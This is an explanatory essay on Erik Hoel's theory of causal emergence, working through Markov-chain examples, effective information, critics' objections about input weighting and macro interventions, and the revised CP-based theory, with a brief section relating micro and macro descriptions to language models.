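# Causal emergence and whether coarse-grained descriptions of networks predict better

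## Micro and macro descriptions, and four meanings of "better"

Causal emergence is the claim that a coarse description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than a fully detailed one. Erik Hoel, a theoretical neuroscientist, proposed a mathematical theory of it in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, and has since revised it. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) illustrates the idea with a thermostat in a room. Anyone who knew the exact state of every particle in the room could in theory predict the thermostat's reading. But a list of particles is a poor answer to what caused the thermostat to read 20°C, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The room's temperature seems a better answer, because the thermostat would have shown a different reading at a different temperature.

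The temperature is nothing over and above the particles, so if the particles already cause the reading, the temperature seems to have nothing left to cause. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, some of them conclude that all causal power belongs to the lowest physical level and that temperature is a convenient shorthand. Hoel thinks it is more than that. How far the two sides disagree depends on what they mean by "better", and sorting that out requires a few basic concepts.

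### States, transitions and groupings

A state fully specifies a system at one moment, at whatever level of detail the description uses. Hoel's *I figured out how to engineer emergence* gives the example of the board game Snakes and Ladders. The state is the square the piece stands on, so the game has 100 states, and a die roll gives each of the next six squares a probability of 1/6. Earlier positions don't affect these probabilities. A system like this, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, is called a Markov chain.

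A transition matrix lists those odds, with a row for each present state and a column for each possible next state. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses one with only four states:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system either moves at random among states 1, 2 and 3 or stays in state 4 forever. Coarse-graining groups several detailed states (microstates) into one broader state (a macrostate). We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into macrostate A and let state 4 be macrostate B. The new matrix has two rows and no randomness, because A always leads to A and B always leads to B.

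Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, and most of them are bad. Suppose we group states 1 and 2 as C and states 3 and 4 as D. The probability of staying in D is 1/3 from state 3 but 1 from state 4, so the label D hides a difference that affects what happens next. The differences hidden by the label A have no such effect.

The microscale is the most detailed description in use, and a macroscale is any description that merges or drops some of that detail. The microscale need not be the bottom level of physics. For example, in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) take the sixteen strings of four binary digits as the microscale and sort them into two macrostates, ON for strings that begin with 0 and OFF for those that begin with 1.

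The micro description always fixes the macro one. If the four-state system is in state 2, it must be in A, but knowing that it is in A does not reveal which of three states it occupies. The system can move from state 1 to state 2 without leaving A, but it cannot leave A without changing its microstate. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience, and *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) includes it in the definition of a coarse-graining. Causal emergence is consistent with supervenience, since every macroscale in Hoel's theory is a function of the microscale beneath it.

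### Why grouping cannot add information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it with playing cards. When all four suits are equally likely, the suit of a hidden card has an entropy of 2 bits, as much as two yes-or-no questions can settle. If someone reveals that the card is red, two suits remain and the entropy drops to 1 bit. Mutual information is the size of that drop:

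I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Colour carries 1 bit about suit. The number on the card carries none, because every suit has the same numbers.

The same calculation works for a system's present and future. If the four-state system starts in each of its states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the remaining case, which averages 1.19 bits. The present microstate therefore carries 0.81 bits of information about the next one. Knowing only the label "A" or "B" also gives 0.81 bits, because states 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows and distinguishing them adds no information. Knowing only "C" or "D" gives 0.31 bits.

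No grouping could have done better than 0.81. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If X is the present microstate, Z = g(X) is a macrostate computed from it, and F is the future, then

I(Z;F) ≤ I(X;F).

A summary of the microstate cannot carry more information about the future than the microstate itself. Z is a function of X, so the pair (X, Z) carries exactly as much information about F as X alone. That total also equals the information Z carries plus whatever X adds once Z is known. The added information can be zero, as it is for A and B, but it cannot be negative, so Z cannot carry more than X. As Chodrow puts it, processing can make a computation tractable or reduce the impact of noise, but it cannot create information.

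Varley and Hoel (2022), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, accept that total mutual information between past and future stays the same or falls at a macroscale. This inequality assumes that both descriptions use the same distribution over microstates. Effective information, the measure in Hoel's original theory, uses a different distribution at each scale, so it can be higher at a macroscale without violating the inequality.

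### Intervention

Mutual information is symmetric. The temperature of a room carries as much information about a thermometer's display as the display carries about the temperature. But warming the room changes the display, whereas forcing the display to read 25°C does not warm the room. Someone has to act on the system to find out which variable affects the other.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the do operator for this purpose. The expression do(x) means setting a variable to the value x from outside, whatever was happening before. Hoel gives the example of a six-state system that has settled in state 6, which always leads back to itself. Someone who only watches the system might conclude that only state 6 leads to state 6. But moving the system to state 5 with do(5) also leads to state 6, so state 6 is sufficient but not necessary for its own recurrence.

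Putting a system in macrostate A means putting it in state 1, 2 or 3, so an intervention on A must specify how to weight those states. Hoel's 2016 paper defines the macro intervention as an equal-weight average over the microstates in the group, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) adopts the same rule. The weighting doesn't matter for A, because all three microstates have the same consequences. For D, the average gives a 2/3 probability of staying in D, which is wrong for both state 3 and state 4. An experimenter who always set the system to D through state 3 would get a different answer from one who always used state 4.

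### Four meanings of "better"

One meaning of "better" is more informative about the future to somebody with complete knowledge. By the data processing inequality, a macro description can match the micro one in this sense but never beat it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, restates Hoel's claim as one about macroscopic information that is relevant for predicting a system's behaviour and is not reducible to microscopic information. That would be false as a claim about what a perfectly informed predictor could do. Hoel rejects this reading, and writes in the 2026 paper that "prediction is not the same thing as causation". Hoel's popular illustrations have been less careful. In the Quanta article Hoel remarks, around midday, that nobody could work out a person's atomic state twelve hours ahead, while a psychological description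 makes it easy to say that the person will be asleep. But "asleep" is much easier to forecast than the position of every atom, and a predictor who knew the state of every atom and had unlimited computing power could forecast it too.

The theory of causal emergence measures something closer to uncertainty per cause, meaning how reliably a cause brings about its effect and how far the effect depends on that cause rather than on others. Hoel calls these sufficiency and necessity. Quanta reports an example with two groups of ten neurons. When six neurons in the first group fire, about six in the second fire in response, but which six is nearly random, and there are 210 possible combinations of six neurons out of ten. The exact pattern in the first group is therefore a very unreliable cause of any exact pattern in the second, but the number of neurons firing in the first group is a reliable cause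 of the number firing in the second.

This difference between the two descriptions is real and consistent with the inequality, because anyone who has the full pattern can count it. Part of the gain comes from predicting less detail. In the extreme case, if all four states of the small chain are put into a single group, the system stays in that group with certainty, so the prediction is perfectly reliable but uninformative. A sensible measure of causal strength therefore has to reward distinguishing between outcomes as well as reliability. The gain also requires noise or overlapping outcomes at the micro level that grouping can remove. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, grants that causal emergence vanishes when every microstate leads with certainty to a next state that no other microstate produces. Some physicists suspect that the universe as a whole is like that, and that noise is only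 a name for what a model leaves out. Hoel replies that the causal models scientists use are almost never of this kind.

Most working scientists probably take "better" to mean lower error when data or computing power is limited. The four-state matrix has twelve independent probabilities to estimate and the two-state matrix has two, so a small sample gives more accurate estimates for the coarse one. Varley and Hoel describe a reductionist "null hypothesis" that macroscales are useful only because computation is limited. In the Quanta article, Aaronson similarly replies to Hoel that even the most orthodox reductionist moves to higher levels of abstraction to make predictions.

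*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows how a coarse variable can help a limited reader without adding information. Its example has three switches, each up or down, with a coupling that acts only on all three at once. Any two of them look unrelated, so a reader who can compare only two variables at a time learns nothing about the first switch from either of the others. The second and third switches are then replaced with a single variable that records whether they match. At the coupling strength Dehghani chose, this variable carries 0.823 bits about the first switch. The pair already contained that information, but the new variable lets the reader get it from a single comparison. A less useful summary, which records only whether both switches are up, yields 0.261 bits.

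Dehghani also describes how a coarse description can misleadingly appear to predict better. In a model neuron with six inputs on two branches, a simple additive model captures 55.0 per cent of the available predictive information when it uses the individual inputs, 81.3 per cent when it uses the two branches, and 98.9 per cent when it uses one variable for the cell body. But the total available information falls as the description gets coarser. A near-perfect share can mean that the coarse description has discarded the information that was hard to capture, so the share is of little use without the total.

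Finally, a description can be better because its relations still hold under interventions and in new situations. Pearl, whom Hoel quotes, describes "deep understanding" as knowing both how things behaved yesterday and how they will behave under new hypothetical circumstances. The relation between room temperature and thermostat reading, for example, will still hold tomorrow, when every particle has moved, and it holds in the room next door. But it fails if the sun falls on the thermostat, because the reading climbs while most of the room stays cool. A complete microscopic model would get that case right too, so a macro relation is not automatically more robust than the full detail. It is useful because it can be reliable without that detail, though only trials under changed conditions can show how far its reliability extends.

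A coarse description can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. The neuron count is a dependable cause, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular neuron will fire. A pattern that predicts well from little data may no longer hold when someone intervenes in the system.

### The levels of a language model

Hoel suggests that the theory could help researchers understand artificial neural networks, and a language model can be described at several levels. The micro level consists of weights and activations. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use, and the activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights as it processes a particular text. Together they determine a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the system usually picks one by a random draw. The macro descriptions include activation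 directions, personas and dispositions. An activation direction is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity that researchers associate with a concept or trait, such as flattery; measuring how far the current activations point that way condenses thousands of numbers into one. A persona is the character the model enacts, such as a patient tutor, treated as a cause shared by many of its outputs. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations, such as admitting mistakes when a user points them out. The data processing inequality applies to a direction score as it does to a temperature, so the score cannot carry more information about the next output than the activations from which researchers computed it. Personas and dispositions are usually estimated from past behaviour, but they too would add no information about the next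 output for someone with the weights, the full text and unlimited computing power. Any advantage these macro descriptions have must lie in cleaner causes, in lower error for people with limited resources, or in relations that continue to hold when the situation changes.

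## Effective information and the objection about its input distribution

Describing a system more coarsely doesn't change the system, so if the coarse description scores higher, the reason is how the score is defined. The original theory of causal emergence uses a score called effective information (EI), which is the number of bits that a system's present state gives about its next state when an experimenter sets every present state equally often. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns had used EI to measure how strongly one part of a system affects another. In a 2013 paper, *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied it to the state of a whole system and compared the results at different scales. Much of the later criticism concerns setting states equally often, because doing this with macrostates is a different experiment from doing it with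 microstates.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

*A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel's post for general readers on The Intrinsic Perspective, gives the example of a faulty light bulb that comes on 80 per cent of the time when its switch is up and never when the switch is down. If an experimenter sets the switch by tossing a coin, the bulb comes on in 40 per cent of trials, so its state has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing the switch's position leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty when it is up and none when it is down, an average of 0.36 bits. The EI is the difference between the entropy and this average, 0.61 bits. A bulb that always obeyed its switch would have an EI of 1 bit.

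The coin toss serves the same purpose as randomisation in a medical trial. If a household left the switch up nearly all year, its records would show little connection between switch and bulb, even if the wiring were perfect. *Flickering Emergences*, a paper on information-theoretic approaches to emergence, describes the equal weighting as a statistical approximation of an experiment, which stops the natural frequency of each state from biasing the result.

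For a system with n states, let Eᵢ be the probabilities of the next state after do(i), which make up row i of the transition matrix, and let Ē be the average of all the rows. Then

EI = H(Ē) − (1/n) Σ H(Eᵢ).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before the experimenter's chosen state is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known. Hoel writes the same quantity as the average divergence of each row from Ē, so a state whose effects match the average adds nothing.

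EI falls short of its maximum, log₂ n, for two reasons. The transitions may be noisy, or several states may lead to the same place. Hoel measures each on a scale from 0 to 1:

determinism = 1 − [(1/n) Σ H(Eᵢ)] / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(Ē) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain successor. Degeneracy is 0 when the trials end in every state equally often, and it rises as they pile up in a few. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the effectiveness of the system. In the subtraction the 1s cancel and leave EI / log₂ n, so

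EI = effectiveness × log₂ n.

One of Hoel's four-state chains is both noisy and degenerate. States 1 and 2 lead with equal probability to 1, 2 or 3, while states 3 and 4 always lead to 4. The noise in the transitions from states 1 and 2 lowers determinism to 0.60. Half of all trials end in state 4, which gives a degeneracy of 0.10. The effectiveness is therefore 0.50, and the EI is 1 bit out of a possible 2.

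The factor log₂ n keeps a description with few states from having the highest EI just because its effectiveness is high. A light switch and a dial with 256 brightness settings can both have an effectiveness of 1, but the EI is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial. A coarse description has fewer states, so its EI can exceed the micro value only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls.

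### Removing noise and removing overlap

Hoel's main example is a chain with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to one of those seven with equal probability. State 8 always leads back to itself.

If an experimenter sets each of the eight states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of them. For state 1, for example, the probability is 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8. So H(Ē) is 3 bits and degeneracy is 0. The first seven rows each have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and the eighth has 0, so the average is 2.46 bits. The EI is therefore 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits (Hoel prints 0.55), and the effectiveness is 0.18. Suppose states 1 to 7 are now grouped into macrostate A, and state 8 becomes macrostate B. Each macrostate always leads to itself, so the two-state description has an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of 1 bit. Grouping cuts log₂ n from 3 to 1 but raises effectiveness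 more than fivefold, so EI rises by about 0.46 bits.

The seven states need not behave identically. Hoel gives a version in which they still never lead to state 8, but their odds of leading to one another differ. For example, state 1 never leads to 6 or 7, and state 2 leads back to itself three times in seven. The experimenter's choice among the seven now somewhat affects which state follows, and the micro EI rises to 0.81 bits. The EI of the two-state description is still 1 bit.

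EI can also rise in a system without noise. The 2013 paper describes a network of six AND gates, each of which is on at the next step only if both its inputs are on now. The network has 64 states and a determinism of 1, but its EI is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6, because many states have the same successor. The best macro description has three elements, eight states and an EI of 3 bits.

One wiring that produces these figures arranges the gates in a ring of three pairs, where both gates in each pair take input from both gates in the pair before it. A pair turns on if both gates in the previous pair were on, and off otherwise. When the previous pair's four possible states are weighted equally, a pair is on with probability 1/4 and off with probability 3/4. That gives 0.81 bits of uncertainty per pair, or 2.43 bits for all three. In the macro description, a pair counts as ON if both its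 gates are on and OFF otherwise. Each macro element then copies the one before it, and an experimenter who sets ON and OFF equally often gets 1 bit from each.

Aaronson's account of the theory uses a variant of Hoel's eight-state chain in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. The variant has the same EI as Hoel's chain, but its EI is lowered by overlap rather than by noise.

| System | States | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
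|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel's eight-state chain | 8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Aaronson's eight-state chain | 8 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Either chain as A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Six AND gates | 64 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 2.43 |
| Three macro elements | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

### The comparison with a noisy channel

Hoel explains these gains by analogy with communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a noisy channel has a capacity, which is the most information its output can carry about its input:

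C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x).

Hoel treats a transition matrix as a channel, with the present state as input and the next state as output. The sender cannot change the channel's noise but can choose how often to use each input, and a good choice avoids the inputs that the channel garbles.

In the four-state chain, only state 4 is free of noise. A sender could use the four states to send two bits per step, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The message 00 10 11 01 00 11 would then take six steps. Only 11, sent as state 4, always arrives intact. Each of the other four symbols in the message has a one-in-three chance of doing so, which gives the whole message a 1-in-81 chance. Alternatively, the sender could use any of the first three states for 0 and state 4 for 1. The message then takes twelve steps but always arrives intact. This reliable rate of 1 bit per step is the channel's capacity. Hoel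 concludes that a macroscale works like an error-correcting code, and that some systems have a "causal capacity" that only a macro description uses in full.

A modeller can change the inputs by leaving states out as well as by grouping them. In another eight-state chain, six states lead to all eight with equal probability, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. The full chain has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model containing only the two stable states has 1 bit. The more freedom a modeller has to group, freeze or omit parts of a system, the closer the best EI can come to the channel capacity, which it can never exceed.

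The analogy is mathematically sound, but it weakens the claim for macroscales. A channel's capacity doesn't depend on which description the sender uses. A sender using all four microstates can also reach 1 bit per step by choosing state 4 half the time. The micro description has a lower EI only because EI is defined by weighting every state equally, including the bad inputs.

Hoel proves that causal emergence cannot occur in a symmetric system, where equal use of the inputs is already the best choice. Suppose we change the eight-state chain so that macrostate B also consists of seven states that lead at random to one another. The microscale now has fourteen states and more noise than before, since no state's successor is certain. Its EI is log₂ 14 − log₂ 7, or exactly 1 bit, the same as the EI of the two-state description. Grouping therefore leaves EI unchanged, even though it removes all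 the noise and raises effectiveness from 0.26 to 1. The gain in the original chain required groups of unequal size, with seven states in one and a single state in the other.

### The objection to resetting the weights

Aaronson made the corresponding objection in 2017 and called the whole effect "a normalization issue". Setting each of the eight microstates equally often puts the system in A seven times out of eight and in B once. The macro calculation discards those weights and sets A and B half the time each. If we keep the weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the macrostate carries

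7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.54 bits,

exactly as much as the microstate. Resetting the weights produces the whole gain.

The result is the same in the other direction. If the experimenter chooses B half the time and divides the other half equally among the seven states of A, the microstate carries 1 bit too. In Hoel's uneven chain, where the seven states differ, the micro description does better than the macro one at either set of weights:

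| Weights on A and B | Even chain, microstates | Even chain, macrostates | Uneven chain, microstates | Uneven chain, macrostates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1 |

Causal emergence is measured by comparing a micro figure from the first row with a macro figure from the second. Within either row, the micro figure is always at least as high as the macro figure, as the data processing inequality requires. The AND gates follow the same pattern. When the 64 microstates are weighted equally, each pair is ON a quarter of the time, and the three macro elements carry 2.43 bits, not 3.

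Hoel had anticipated part of this objection. *When the map is better than the territory* suggests that an experimenter need not impose the macro weights, because nature may drive a system with regular inputs, some of which may match a macroscale. Aaronson replies that unknown influences could also produce many other weightings. If nature did set A and B equally often, the second row of the table would apply to both descriptions, and they would tie.

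Hoel's main answer, in The Intrinsic Perspective, is that each intervention is defined at a particular scale. Someone testing a light switch puts it up half the time and down the other half. Under Aaronson's proposal, the tester would have to weight each position by the number of arrangements of atoms that realise it. If "up" had nine times as many arrangements as "down", the EI of a perfectly reliable switch would drop from 1 bit to 0.47, even with the same wiring. Hoel objects that this brings microscopic information into a macroscopic experiment, and that nobody tests causes this way. For example, a randomised trial of a cancer treatment does not correspond to a set of randomised trials on the patients' molecules.

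This is a convincing defence of equal weights at the macroscale, because the strength of a switch should not depend on a count of atoms. But the micro score in Hoel's own comparison depends on a similar count. If A contained 999 interchangeable states instead of seven, the micro EI of the chain would fall from 0.54 to about 0.01 bits, while the macro EI would stay at 1. Hoel presents this as a case in which causal emergence grows, yet only the number of interchangeable states has changed. If such a count should not affect the score of a switch, it is hard to see why it should affect the score of the microscale.

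Hoel also argues that using identical interventions at both scales makes comparing them meaningless. Suppose a system has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro model leaves out D. If a fair comparison means intervening only on A, B and C at both scales, the "micro" model also leaves out D, so it no longer describes the microscale. But Aaronson's condition requires only that the macro weights be those the micro intervention produces, and D can still vary.

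According to Hoel, critics must either give up comparing scales or accept that causal emergence is possible. But channel capacity allows a comparison without counting atoms or imposing one scale's weights on the other, because each description uses the weights that maximize its information. In the even chain, both descriptions reach 1 bit. In the uneven chain, the macro description reaches 1 bit and the micro description reaches at least 1.15. A macro description can never have the higher capacity, since any choice of macrostates can also be made by choosing among microstates.

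Hoel does accept one criticism as serious, which is that nobody has proved EI is the unique or best measure of causal strength, and a better measure might not show the effect.

### What setting a macrostate means

The theory also uses equal weighting to define an intervention on a macrostate, by averaging over its microstates. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that this averaging is flawed because it makes interventions on macro variables ambiguous and makes the result of coarse-graining depend on when one does it.

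*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates the ambiguity with total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A patient can have a medium total through low HDL and high LDL or through medium levels of both, and the risks may be very different. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore has no single effect. An equal-weight average over all the ways of doing it would not describe what happens to a patient whose doctor used one particular way.

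One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's draft, whose comments the journal published, doubted that this example damages the theory. If HDL and LDL have opposite effects, merging them should lower the measured causal power, so a search for the highest EI ought to reject the merger. That is true of bad cases, but the search can still choose an ambiguous grouping. Suppose we change only state 3 of the four-state chain, so that it leads back to itself half the time, to states 1 and 2 a fifth of the time each, and to state 4 a tenth of the time. States 1 and 2 still lead at random to 1, 2 or 3, and state 4 still leads to itself. The micro EI is 0.75 bits. Of the fifteen possible groupings, the one with the highest EI is still A (states 1 to 3) and B (state 4), at 0.89 bits. But "put the system in A" is now ambiguous, because the system is certain to stay in A at the next step if it is put in state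 1 or 2, and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving if it is put in state 3.

Another reviewer explained that this matters more than ordinary averaging because the versions of the cause itself differ. The effect therefore depends on how the experimenter brought the cause about, which violates a standard assumption of causal models. A drug trial, by contrast, can legitimately average over patients who respond differently to the drug.

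The changed chain also shows the fault that concerns the order of operations. Eberhardt and Lee say that abstraction (coarse-graining) and marginalisation (dropping the intermediate steps) do not commute. In the coarse model, A leads to A with probability 29/30, the average over its three states. Applying that twice gives a 93.4 per cent chance that the system is still in A after two steps. Following the microstates for two steps and then coarse-graining gives 92.8 per cent. The results differ because the coarse model assumes at every step that the system is evenly spread over A, when in fact it collects in state 3, the state with a way out. After twenty steps the coarse model gives a 51 per cent chance that the system has never left A, and the true figure is 43 per cent.

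Neither fault occurs in Hoel's even eight-state chain or in the AND gates as wired in pairs, because the microstates in each group have identical consequences. The uneven chain also avoids both faults when it is grouped into A and B, because none of the seven states in A leads out of A. But a high EI does not guarantee that a grouping avoids these faults. Anyone who wants to control a system through a macrostate has to check separately that what comes next is the same for all its microstates, and researchers on causal abstraction require something similar.

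### Whether the gain is causal

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubts that a rise in EI amounts to a gain in causal power. He points out that Hoel relies on an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening on X changes Y. That account grew out of scientific method and is good at identifying useful causal explanations, but it was never meant to settle whether a higher level has causal powers of its own. A second problem is that every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on the microstates beneath it, which philosophers call a "fat-handed" intervention, so an experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

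Dewhurst has a similar doubt about the word "emergence". Grouping states 1 to 7 changes only the description, so any emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what people can explain and predict and adds nothing to the world. Dewhurst still thinks EI is valuable for identifying systems for which a coarse description is more useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "real patterns" for regularities that are objectively there in the detail but visible only in a more compact description, and Dewhurst thinks Hoel has found a way to measure something like them.

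Hoel and his critics disagree less about metaphysics than their vocabulary suggests. Hoel accepts that macrostates supervene on microstates. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) write in *Consilience in Causation* that stronger macro causation may mean more causal work, more information or more explanation, depending on the measure. A critic who accepts only that macrostates explain more would disagree with them about little except whether to call this stronger causation.

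Comolatti and Hoel's broader aim is to show that causal emergence is not peculiar to EI. They examine a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics and other fields, and find that all can be higher at a macroscale and that EI is the most conservative. They argue that the measures agree because nearly all combine sufficiency with necessity. One of the simplest, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause.

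Eells's measure shows what remains of Hoel's claim after Aaronson's objection. In the even eight-state chain, the probability of reaching state 1 is 1/7 from state 1 and averages 6/49 from the other seven states. State 1's causal strength for its own recurrence is the difference, only about 0.02. Macrostate A has the maximum causal strength of 1, because the system always stays in A if it starts there and never enters A from outside. Part of this gap arises only because the system is more likely to be somewhere in A than in state 1.

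We can remove that advantage by keeping the effect fixed. Suppose the effect is that the system is in A at the next step. State 1 is fully sufficient for it, so a predictor who knows the microstate is as certain of the outcome as one who knows only that the system is in A. But state 1 is not necessary, because an experimenter who chose one of the other seven states at random would get the same result six times out of seven. The causal strength of state 1 for this effect is therefore 1/7, while that of A is still 1. Weighting the alternatives differently would change the figure of 1/7, but A would still score higher as long as at least one other state in A got some weight. Adding more interchangeable states to A would make each single state even less necessary and leave A's score at 1.

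This is "better" in the sense of a cleaner cause, as in the thermostat example. The extra bits of EI are much weaker evidence for it, since they depend on the relative sizes of the groups and can vanish, as in the fourteen-state chain, when grouping removes just as much noise. They don't make the macrostate more informative to someone who knows the microstate. They are also no evidence of lower error from limited data, because EI is calculated from a transition matrix that is already known exactly. Whether the relation would hold under new conditions is a separate question, and the changed four-state chain is a reason for caution, since its best-scoring macrostate gives a wrong forecast after only two steps.

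## The revised theory and causal contributions across scales

In Causal Emergence 2.0, his 2025 revision of the theory, Hoel replaced EI with a different score and stopped looking for a single best scale. A preprint appeared that spring, and the journal *Patterns* published the final version in January 2026. In *Now published*, a post announcing the work, Hoel writes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws", and that EI was one reason some readers remained unconvinced.

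The paper gives two reasons for the change. First, the original theory detected causal emergence only if the experimenter set the states of each scale equally often, and Hoel now agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on an assumption built into one measure. Second, the original theory picked the scale with the highest EI and ignored the rest. Engineers can describe a computer by its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. Hoel wanted a theory that could assign some causal contribution to each of these levels.

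### A score without the size factor

The revision starts from two probabilities. For a cause c and an effect e,

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause than c).

For the faulty light bulb, "up" has a sufficiency of 0.8 for "on" and a necessity of 1, because the bulb never comes on when the switch is down. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives 0.8, which is Eells's measure of causal strength. Comolatti and Hoel call sufficiency and necessity "causal primitives".

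Determinism is the information-theoretic counterpart of sufficiency. The counterpart of necessity is specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy. Hoel's score for a whole scale, CP (for causal primitives), is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

CP is 1 if every state leads with certainty to its own distinct next state, and 0 if the present state gives no information about the next. When the experimenter sets all states equally often, CP equals the original theory's effectiveness, which is EI divided by its size factor, log₂ n. For the even eight-state chain, CP rises from 0.18 at the microscale to 1 for the macrostates A and B.

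Without the size factor, a light switch and a dial with 256 settings both have a CP of 1. Hoel therefore breaks ties in favour of the description with more states.

### Gains along a path

A path begins at the microscale and merges states step by step, so that each scale is a coarse-graining of the one before it. Hoel chooses the scale with the highest CP as the endpoint and takes the longest path of valid scales that leads there. To test validity, he starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both scales, and discards any macroscale whose forecasts differ from the true ones. This deals with one of Eberhardt and Lee's objections, because the macrostate A in the altered four-state chain, which gave a wrong forecast after two steps, would fail the test.

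The gain at each step, ΔCP, is that scale's causal contribution, and the sum of the gains is the system's degree of causal emergence. One of Hoel's examples has eight states in two groups of four, with the members of each group interchangeable. Its CP is 0.14 at the microscale and 0.41 when each group is a macrostate. One chain that reproduces these figures stays in its present group with probability 6/7 and crosses to the other with probability 1/7, landing on each member of the group equally often. If we merge states in the two groups alternately, the path is as follows:

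| States | Information about next state (bits) | log₂ n | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.136 | |
| 7 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 0.143 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 2.58 | 0.158 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 0.169 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.204 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.58 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.177 |

Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread with a quantity called emergent complexity. Each gain is divided by the total to give a share pᵢ, and the emergent complexity is the entropy of the shares:

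EC = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Emergent complexity is 0 if one step supplies the whole gain, and log₂ L if all L steps contribute equally. In the first system, the last step supplies 65 per cent of the gain, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits out of a possible 2.58. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy". In a second system, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, and larger gains come earlier on the path. Its emergent complexity is 2.07 bits in the preprint and 2.56 in the journal version. Its total gain is only 0.13, about half that of the first system, so one system can have more emergent complexity than another but less causal emergence.

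Emergent complexity depends heavily on how the path is built. If we merge all of one group in the first system before starting on the other, the endpoint and the number of steps stay the same, but CP falls at two of the six steps. Some shares are then negative, so the entropy formula no longer applies. Hoel acknowledges that relying on one chosen path is a limitation.

Merging states one at a time can also make a simple system look complex. In another of Hoel's examples, CP rises from 0.66 to 1 as four interchangeable states become one macrostate. If the other four states each lead back to themselves, the three mergers add 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 to CP. The emergent complexity is then 1.57 bits, almost the maximum for three steps, although the system has only one obvious grouping. With two interchangeable states instead of four, a single merger would produce the whole gain and the emergent complexity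 would be 0.

### All partitions at once

In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every possible grouping of states, so the result no longer depends on a single path. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Each grouping's gain is its CP minus the highest CP of any finer grouping whose groups can be merged to form it. The groupings with a positive gain make up what the paper calls the emergent hierarchy.

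Most groupings are useless. In one six-state example, the microscale has a CP of 0.63. A typical grouping lowers it to 0.13 because its macrostates mix states with different consequences. Another grouping with the same number of macrostates, which pairs the states appropriately, raises it to 0.84. In a five-state example, only five of the 52 groupings have a positive gain. The largest gain comes from grouping the two states the system cycles between, grouping the two where it ends up, and leaving the starting state on its own.

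Jansma and Hoel classify systems by which groupings of states produce the gains. In a bottom-heavy system, the gains are concentrated in groupings that merge only a few states, and in a top-heavy system, in groupings that leave only a few macrostates. To see what produces each type, they grew networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. New nodes were more likely to attach to well-connected ones, and the researchers varied the strength of this tendency. A weak tendency produced bottom-heavy systems and a strong one produced top-heavy systems. Emergent complexity peaked near the strength that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links.

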